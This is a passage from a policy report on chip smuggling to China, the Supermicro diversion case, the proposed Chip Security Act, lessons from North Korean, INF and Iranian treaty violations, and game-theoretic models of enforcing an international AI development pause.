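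Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2% of Koopmanschap and Barten's worldwide figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, they could complete more than 100 simultaneous training runs of 10^25 operations each in 30 days.

The true number could be much higher or lower. Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS use statistical models to estimate the rest, but they have to assume how much smuggling stays hidden. The total is twice the known amount if half stays hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% does.

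Feldgoise gives two reasons why smuggling is easy. American companies design most AI chips but have them made abroad, so the chips may never pass through American customs. The chips also change hands several times, from the designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and the buyer in any of these sales can be a smuggler.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds AI servers. The Department of Justice describes the case in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

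Prosecutors allege that the defendants had a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro delivered them through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. At $25,000 per chip, $510 million would buy at most about 20,000 chips, the number the operator in the earlier flexHEG example needed for its forbidden training run.

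According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for all its servers.

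For a company audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro servers. They reused some of them in December, when the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then stuck them on the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this. The Department of Justice calls it an attempt to pass the inspection, but does not say whether the inspector was deceived.

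On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea establishes that Sun took part in a conspiracy, but it doesn't prove every detail of the indictment or the guilt of the other two defendants. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says that the defendants deceived it.

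If the allegations are true, the December inspection came about seven months after the spring shipments of servers left for China. Even an inspector who recognized the dummies at once could only have prevented later shipments. In seven months, 20,000 H100s could have completed the 115,000-H100-day training run in Shavit's example more than 30 times.

### What an identity check would have added

An inspector who only reads labels can't recognize a dummy with a genuine label. Inspection sensitivity is then close to zero, and it doesn't help to examine more boxes. BIS could have tested the chips themselves in three steps:

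1. Supermicro gives BIS a list of the servers it sold, with the public keys of the chips in each.
2. After arriving, the inspector receives a random selection of serial numbers from BIS, finds those servers and connects them to power.
3. BIS has each chip sign a new random number, as in a location check, and compares the signature with its list.

A dummy would fail at the second step because it doesn't start. If every server in the warehouse is a dummy, inspectors need to test only one. If smugglers keep some real servers to make the test harder, inspectors need to test more. They need to test five servers for a 95% chance of finding a dummy if half are dummies, and 29 if a tenth are. At half an hour per server, five would take a morning and 29 about two days.

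Smugglers might build a small computer into each dummy to relay the random number to the real chip in China. Inspectors could prevent this by running the test on an isolated network. The smugglers could also copy the chips' keys, but they would have to do it for every server they replaced.

The test would also make it harder for a friendly auditor to cover for the buyer. If BIS chooses the servers and checks the signatures itself, an auditor can't report that a missing server is present. A dishonest auditor could still claim the power had failed, so BIS would have to treat an incomplete test as a reason to send someone else.

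Even so, a signature proves only that a chip was there on the day of the test, and the buyer could ship it to China the next day. Inspectors would have to come back, or have the chips send regular check-ins. They could also have asked why a company would leave so many expensive servers in a warehouse. Servers in boxes can't send check-ins, so missed check-ins would have given BIS a reason to visit months earlier. They wouldn't have been enough to prove that chips were missing, because, as CSIS points out, large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

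### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is considering a law that would make some form of checking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised version in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defense bill. It would require exported data-center AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. The text lists four kinds:

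| Permitted mechanism | How it might have worked in the Supermicro case |
|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination | It depends on whether the auditors tested the chips or only read labels |
| Periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable | Supermicro could not have vouched for the servers, because a company has to keep continuous control of the chips to qualify under the American-company option |
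| Location checks based on the delay of a chip's replies | The dummies could not have answered, and the real chips would have answered too slowly from China |
| Other mechanisms that give Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip | It depends on the mechanism |

Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions or companies. For example, it could accept statements from a large American cloud company but demand location checks from a new firm in Southeast Asia. If it accepted audits alone, a buyer might satisfy the law with visits like those that Company-1 allegedly prepared for.

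Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The buyer could prepare for them, as Sun and the other broker allegedly did in December 2025. "Periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could still require them in its regulations. Commerce would also have to specify what an auditor must test, because the Act's text doesn't specify this.

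The bill has become slower and weaker since 2025:

| | May 2025 version | June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanisms required | Within 180 days of the law taking effect | Within one year |
| Duty to report diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year, if Commerce decides to include it |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them |

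If the bill becomes law in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the basic mechanisms. Rehman calculates that stronger ones might not be required until about four years after the law passes. Commerce could require either sooner.

The reporting duty matters most for tampering. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce to write a rule that "includes" this duty. Under the June version, the rule only "may include" it. If it does, companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would also have to report evidence that someone has tried to disable, fake or get around the mechanism.

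Such a duty would help with the attribution problem, because prosecutors often can't prove why a chip stopped replying but may be able to prove that a company knew and didn't report it. The "reasonable time" is a grace period like the one in the check-in example, with the same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

The assessment of stronger mechanisms would include an estimate of the cost of tampering with chips on a large scale, which Petrie and Aarne found very hard to determine. The text does not provide for experiments, so the estimate might come from experts' opinions. Funding laboratories to attack real chips would make it much more useful.

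The bill does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks, kill switches, or devices that stop a chip working outside a permitted area. It allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which inspectors need to choose a random sample. Commerce may also waive the requirements if they place too heavy a burden on American competitiveness, among other conditions, but it must give Congress 30 days' notice and its reasons.

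### Status in December 2026

The Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 0, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. The House passed its defense bill on July 22. That month, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. Semafor later reported that the White House opposed all three.

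On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the bills to the defense bill. The leaders expected to release the final defense bill within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law. But it was not yet law on December 4, and the final text may differ from Huizenga's version on points such as the reporting duty.

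### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

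Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But later that month NVIDIA decided to make its monitoring software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, which fits Foster's account. CSIS estimates that the firmware for location checks would cost under $1 million, and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers to measure the delays would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is about 0.5% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

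Building a location check is easier than making it withstand tampering, and NVIDIA may have meant only that it could build one. CSIS, writing about the 2025 version, warns that smugglers could fool the checks with proxies or artificial delays. These tricks could defeat checks based on a chip's internet address, but they can't make a distant chip pass a signed delay measurement unless the smugglers have also copied the chip's key.

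CSIS also notes that many data centers have little or no internet connection, often for security reasons. They could use audits instead of location checks, since the bill allows either. CSIS and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argue that location checks could give hackers a new way into the chips. A check that only signs a number and sends it back should add less risk than software that can also change how the chip works, but any program that accepts messages from outside can have flaws.

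Another objection is that monitoring could hurt sales of American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over claims that its H20 chips contained a backdoor for tracking or disabling them. NVIDIA denied the claims. CSIS fears that customers in other countries may also come to prefer chips without American monitoring. If they do, inspectors will be able to check fewer chips.

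Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip, and the chip could connect only after someone had verified the license. This license is similar to the operating license described earlier.

### Penalties for companies

Violating the Chip Security Act would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows prison terms of up to 20 years and criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation. Commerce can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction and bar a company from trading in controlled American goods. For $2.5 billion of illegal sales, the civil fine could in principle reach $5 billion. Liaw, Chang and Sun each faced up to 30 years in prison on the original three charges.

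Penalties can be far lower than the maximum. Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, and Fortune (2026) reports that it paid the Justice Department a $150,000 fine. The company is much larger now, with sales of $12.7 billion in a recent quarter, or more than $150,000 every two minutes.

Prosecutors have begun to bring cases more often. In December 2025, more than three years after the controls began, they announced the first conviction for smuggling AI technology, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). The scheme involved chips worth over $160 million. In the same investigation, the government seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The department's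 *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes charges against three people over planned shipments through Thailand. Prosecutors have also charged four people in a separate case in Florida.

These cases still cover only part of the trade. At $25,000 each, 450,000 smuggled chips would be worth about $11 billion. The Supermicro case and the first conviction together involve less than $2.7 billion, at most about a quarter of that total. The true share is probably smaller, because server prices include more than the chips and some of Company-1's servers may not have gone to China.

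By the same reasoning as in the inspection game, a one-in-four chance of punishment deters a smuggler only if the penalty is at least three times the profit. If the chance is one in 20, the penalty has to be at least 19 times the profit. Few people would smuggle chips if they expected a long prison sentence, so those who do probably think their risk is low. Policy changes may encourage them. The Next Web notes that in December 2025 and January 2026 the US government loosened its rules on selling some older AI chips to China, while prosecutors were pursuing people for illegal shipments.

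For an established company, losing its supply of chips may be worse than a fine. A firm that rents out AI computing has to keep buying newer chips or its customers will leave. NVIDIA and the server makers can refuse to sell to it within days, on much weaker evidence than a court would need. Supermicro's compliance staff used this power to put Company-1's shipments on hold, but according to the indictment, senior people at Supermicro had the holds removed.

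The threat does little to deter a company that exists only to smuggle, because it has no other customers or reputation to lose and its owners can start another under a new name. Regulators could ask new buyers for a deposit, or allow them a second shipment only after inspectors have tested the first. At $25,000 per chip, a buyer limited to 1,000 chips between inspections could divert about $25 million worth before anyone noticed, compared with the roughly $500 million worth that Company-1 allegedly diverted in a few weeks.

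### Why penalties work less well against states

The FBI could arrest Liaw and Sun because they were in California. When prosecutors announced the charges, it could not arrest Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, or the customers in China who allegedly received the servers. A foreign government that wants the chips can protect the people who bring them in. US courts cannot imprison a foreign government, and they can collect a fine from one only if it chooses to pay or has property they can seize.

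Withholding supply is more promising, but its effect depends on how much supply the state still has to lose. The United States already bars China from buying the best AI chips, so it can't threaten to take them away. It could still stop approving sales of older chips such as the H200, which it allows case by case, but that threat weakens as China's own chips improve. A country such as Malaysia, whose data centers rely on imported American chips, has more reason to cooperate with inspectors.

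The Chip Security Act also would not apply to chips inside the United States or give other countries the right to inspect them. This causes little difficulty when American officials check a company that wants to buy American chips, but a rival state would be unlikely to accept such a one-sided arrangement in a treaty. It would probably demand inspections of American data centers in return.

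## North Korea, the INF Treaty and Iran: what followed when violations were found

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published an article called "After Detection, What?" Governments were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect a secret one. Iklé argued that a government considering a violation also thinks about how other states will respond when they find out. However good the inspections are, it may go ahead if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

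In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) divided the possible consequences of a violation into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé had little faith in world opinion because people forget quickly. He also thought that sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect some other policy.

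Restoring the earlier military balance would not deter much either. A violator that expected only this response would gain if it escaped detection and lose nothing if it was caught. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Other states would have to show they were ready to go further, by spending more on defense and risking an arms race.

The inspection game described earlier reduced all this to r, the chance that punishment follows detection. But the delay before punishment also matters, as does whether the violator still has what it gained when punishment comes.

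### North Korea: a quick finding and a slow response

North Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on April 10, 1992. On May 4 it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspections began the same month, according to the agency's report to the United Nations Security Council. Inspectors soon found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match the waste from producing it. Their analysis suggested that the country had more plutonium than it admitted, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

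Samples from two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had produced. But one site had been covered with earth and landscaped that fall. At talks in Vienna from November 30 to December 1, according to the IAEA, North Korean officials said that taking samples during a visit would not be "normal".

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused. According to an account published by the United Nations, North Korea gave notice on March 12 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on April 1 the IAEA's Board of Governors found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. On May 11 the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, for a resolution that urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The anti-nuclear group WISE reported that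 North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, one day before it would have taken effect.

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the US negotiator, said sanctions played a major part in North Korea's decision. The Security Council hadn't imposed any, so the prospect of sanctions may have been enough to persuade North Korea.

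The freeze lasted about eight years, until it collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the treaty with one day's notice, saying it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after that test, through Resolution 1718, about 13 and a half years after the IAEA's finding.

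Detection worked well in North Korea. The IAEA reached a formal finding 11 months after the false declaration, even though North Korea kept inspectors away from the best evidence. The response delayed the weapon but didn't prevent it. One reason may be that few governments felt threatened enough to do more. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the treaty took little interest in North Korea's violation, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

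### The INF Treaty: eleven years from suspicion to withdrawal

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, after which each side relied on its own intelligence.

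Russia probably began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty allowed flights of more than 500 km from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia therefore fired the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each flight looked permissible, but together they tested a missile that the treaty banned. An AI developer could similarly split a forbidden training run into parts that each look permissible, so a verifier would need to compare records from different sites and dates.

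The American response came in stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2008 | The United States identifies suspicious activity |
| Late 2011 | Officials begin to inform members of Congress |
| 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | It accuses Russia publicly |
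| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| December 2017 | The United States announces economic measures against those who built it, and begins research on a missile of its own |
| February 2019 | The United States gives notice of withdrawal |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends |

For years Russia denied that the missile existed. It acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its Russian name in late 2017, and then claimed that its range was under 500 km. According to Coats, Russia also kept demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. In January 2019 Russia invited foreign military attachés to see the missile's canister. American and NATO officials stayed away, partly because seeing the canister would not show how far the missile could fly.

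An operator accused of tampering could use the same tactics. It could show inspectors chips it had never altered, or ask for details of the evidence and use them to improve its methods. The agreed procedure for investigating anomalies would also have to specify which tests can settle an accusation and how much the accuser has to reveal.

Public information about the deployment is vague. In February 2017, The Moscow Times (2017) reported two batteries at a test range and one elsewhere in Russia, while the Congressional Research Service describes them as two brigades. In late 2018, Coats mentioned "multiple battalions" but did not say how many missiles there were.

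The response did not deprive Russia of any of them. Withdrawal only freed the United States to build similar missiles, and Iklé had expected that kind of restoration to fail as a deterrent. By then Russia had been developing its own for more than a decade. In June 2019 NATO's defense ministers said they had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The American defense secretary, James Mattis, had said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". If other officials agreed, that may help explain why the United States kept to the treaty for so long.

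### Iran: sanctions, a deal and two wars

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including a uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA then established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. Its Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and UN sanctions followed in December 2006, but Iran kept enriching uranium. The American and Israeli governments reportedly also sabotaged that work with Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recounts.

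In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties expected that Russia or China might veto any attempt to restore the sanctions, so the deal reversed the usual procedure. Just Security describes how this *snapback* worked:

1. A party to the deal told the Security Council that Iran had seriously broken its commitments.
2. The Council's president had to put forward a resolution to *continue* the relief.
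3. If the Council did not pass it within 30 days, the old sanctions returned.

If the party that complained was a permanent member of the Security Council, it could veto the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, because a veto would have brought the sanctions back.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt, according to a letter quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. A state that has abandoned an agreement may therefore struggle to use its penalties.

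On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because it had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks nine days later. The Board's finding probably didn't cause Israel's attack, since an operation that large takes much longer than a day to prepare.

France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback on August 28. They had offered to extend its deadline if Iran became more open about its nuclear program (Davenport, 2025, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*), but the two sides could not agree. After October 18, Russia or China could have blocked the sanctions with a veto, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The sanctions returned on September 28 (EEAS, 2025, *Statement by the High Representative on the reintroduction of nuclear sanctions*).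 They include an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enrichment (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*). Russia and China had denounced the procedure as an abuse of the Council's authority. Iran responded to the sanctions' return by moving to suspend a recent agreement with the IAEA (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

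The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in November 2026, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28 that year, in a war that also damaged nuclear facilities. Iran refuses to discuss new inspections while the United States threatens further attacks.

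The IAEA can't say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* gives the last known stock as 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten "significant quantities", each roughly the amount needed to make a nuclear bomb. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but had not seen it for 17 months.

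IAEA inspectors have also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. They had to cancel a visit planned for the day the bombing began. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

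### Where the time went

The table divides each case into the same stages. Iran appears twice because the IAEA made two separate findings.

| Case | Violation to detection | Detection to public finding | Finding to response | Did the violator keep its gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Less than 7 months after the false declaration | About 4 months | 19 months to the Agreed Framework, 13.5 years to Resolution 1718 | Yes, after a delay |
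| INF Treaty | A few years at most | About 6 years | 3.5 years to economic measures, 5 years to the end of the treaty | Yes |
| Iran, 2005 finding | About 17 years | 3 years | 15 months to UN sanctions, almost 10 years to the deal | Partly: the deal limited enrichment for a few years |
| Iran, 2025 finding | 15 years or more | About 6 years | 1 day to the strikes, 108 days to UN sanctions | Unclear: it lost the plants, but the uranium is missing |

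The table includes only cases in which deterrence failed. It leaves out governments that decided not to cheat because they feared the consequences, so we can't tell from it how often the threat of punishment works. Better detection would have saved little time in the INF case, because the United States spent 11 years deciding what to do about activity it had already noticed.

A forbidden AI training run could finish long before a response this slow took effect. In the earlier example of a 60-day run, the verifier had 30 days to confirm the violation and stop the run. The snapback alone takes 30 days, which would leave no time to confirm the violation or decide whether to file a complaint. In Iran's case, that decision came six years after the first open breach of the limits. An automatic penalty doesn't require a vote, but someone still has to start the process.

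### Responses proposed for AI

Researchers have written much less about responding to violations of an AI agreement than about detecting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves out enforcement, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave out the institutions that would penalize a violator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists options such as sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks and breaking the same rules in return. Because most of these hurt both sides, it expresses hope that the threat alone will be enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds penalties that act on the chips themselves, such as revoking their operating licenses.

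The main proposals compare roughly as follows:

| Response | Speed | Cost to the states that respond | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to renew operating licenses | Days | Low, unless their own companies depend on the chips | High if the licenses lapse by default and the operator hasn't bypassed them |
| Stop supplying chips | Days to stop, but months or years to have much effect | Lost sales | High while the violator depends on imports |
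| Impose sanctions | A month at best, often years | Lost trade | Low against a large economy |
| End their own restraint | Immediate | They lose the safety the agreement gave them | High, but it may not deter |
| Use force | Days, if they have prepared | Possibly a war | Low against a state with nuclear weapons |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the most detailed procedure. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the accusation within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, an Executive Council can order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions.

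The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and its decisions would generally require both to agree. Either could presumably block a finding against itself, so the procedure would work best against other countries. The draft also lets any member act alone on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence, with the Council reviewing the action afterward. That member would then have to persuade other governments by itself. Roberts describes how hard this became for the United States after it failed to convince its allies in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons.

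A government may also blame a violation on one of its companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, since they should notice them before a foreign verifier does. Failure to report one would then suggest that the government was involved.

### Who can stop a license

An operating license works like the snapback because the chips stop unless someone acts to keep them running. How quickly they stop depends on who must sign a renewal.

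Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running. This protects operators from a government that wants to switch off a rival's chips for political reasons, but it also lets one friendly government keep a violator's chips running. The 2025 draft agreement mentions requiring several states to all approve. Any of them could then stop the chips, as any party to the Iran deal could restore the sanctions.

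Suppose five states can sign. Each has a 10% chance of protecting a given violator, and a 5% chance of refusing an honest operator for political reasons. If the states decide independently, the results are:

| Signatures needed to renew | Chance that a violator keeps its license | Chance that an honest operator loses its license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Almost zero |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
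| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

A majority rule looks best, but allies rarely decide independently. If three of the five signatories belong to the same alliance, they could keep each other's chips running whatever the evidence. The states would have to choose signatories so that no alliance has a majority, but rival powers may not accept an arrangement that lets the other side and neutral states together shut down their data centers.

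Licenses could also solve a problem that resembles Iran's missing 440.9 kg of uranium. Aarne and Petrie point out that a government could hide chips and claim to have lost them. If those chips need licenses, the verifier can disable them remotely by refusing to renew the licenses, which is impossible with uranium. Refusing does no harm to a government that really lost its chips. This works only for chips with an intact license check.

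### Does dependence on imported chips make punishment quick?

Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for advanced AI chips. A supplier can cancel deliveries in days without asking the Security Council. Old chips also lose value quickly compared with new ones. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, a state that gets no new chips will, after a year, have 40% of what it would have had if it had kept pace. North Korea and Russia faced no comparable threat, because they could make for themselves what their weapons required.

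But a state could keep using the chips it already has. After 60 days without deliveries, it would still have 86% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and if it had enough chips to start the forbidden run, it would have enough to finish. Cutting off supply would therefore punish the violation without stopping it. It could still deter a state that expects to need new chips for many years.

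The threat of cutting off chip imports will deter a state less as it learns to make its own. After a year without imports, a state that makes half of its new chips would have 70% of the computing power it wanted. One that makes 90% would have 94%, so the penalty would hardly affect it. Each cutoff also gives a state a reason to build more chip factories, so a supplier that uses the threat often may soon lose its leverage.

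Licenses lose their effect over time in the same way. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state with its own chip industry could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without safeguards. They think this would at least be slow enough for others to react, and suggest spreading out the supply chain so that no state or alliance can make chips alone. But states would have to accept depending permanently on their rivals, and the governments most likely to consider a violation have the strongest reasons to refuse.

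### Ending restraint and using force

A state that discovers a violation can stop following the rules itself, without anyone's permission. If it already has the chips, it may be able to catch up quickly, unlike the United States when it left the INF Treaty in 2019. The threat to do so is also credible, because a government that thinks its rival is advancing quickly will want to do the same.

Whether the threat deters depends on how dangerous both sides think a race would be. Aarne and Petrie model two rival states that can either keep an agreement or race to develop AI. They find that a roughly 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep a state in the agreement if it values winning about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and has a 75% chance of winning by racing first. In a simplified calculation where the existing balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing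 or a catastrophe is worth 0, racing first is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 with no risk of catastrophe, but only 0.99 with a 12% risk.

The result depends heavily on the size of the head start. If racing first gives a state a 90% chance of winning, the risk of catastrophe has to reach about 26% before the state prefers the agreement. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will race in both cases. Late detection gives the violator a longer lead, so it weakens the threat as well as delaying the response.

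The 2025 draft agreement also permits cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A government whose data centers had just been attacked would find that promise hard to keep, especially if it denied the violation. States attacked Iran, which has no known nuclear weapons, but did not attack Russia over the 9M729 missile. The United States and China have the most AI chips, and both have nuclear weapons.

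Large data centers are easier to destroy than buried enrichment plants, and a strike during a training run could keep the violator from finishing the model. After the run ends, the violator may already have copied the model to another country. A strike could also end inspections, as happened in Iran, and leave the verifier unable to tell how many chips survived or where they are.

The agreement needs a separate rule for withdrawal, because a violator can leave before anyone punishes it. North Korea had to give only three months' notice in 1993. The 2025 draft agreement requires 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over its AI chips or make them permanently unusable. A state that wants to keep its chips will refuse, and other governments will then have to choose among the same responses as before. The 2025 proposal therefore mentions stronger measures governments could prepare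 in advance, such as installing kill switches in each other's data centers or placing the most important data centers in third countries that could seize them.

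## A 2026 model of an AI pause: detection speed, response time and cost

Governments took years to respond effectively to violations by North Korea, Russia and Iran. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated how much time governments would have to respond if two rival states agreed to pause frontier AI development and one of them secretly continued. The model, published in November 2026, is meant to test proposals such as *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China pause for five years. *Plan A* comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI development.

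### The players and what they want

One state, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race to develop AI. If it accepts, each pays its share of the monitoring in advance, then either pauses or secretly advances. If only one state advances and the other finds out in time, the other can restart its program, and then both race.

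Gan gives each state a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the outcome, which the two share equally unless one breaks out alone. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe, which wipes out both values, is 10% if both states pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. This produces four payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to the state | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
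| Both pause | 2.5 | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 |
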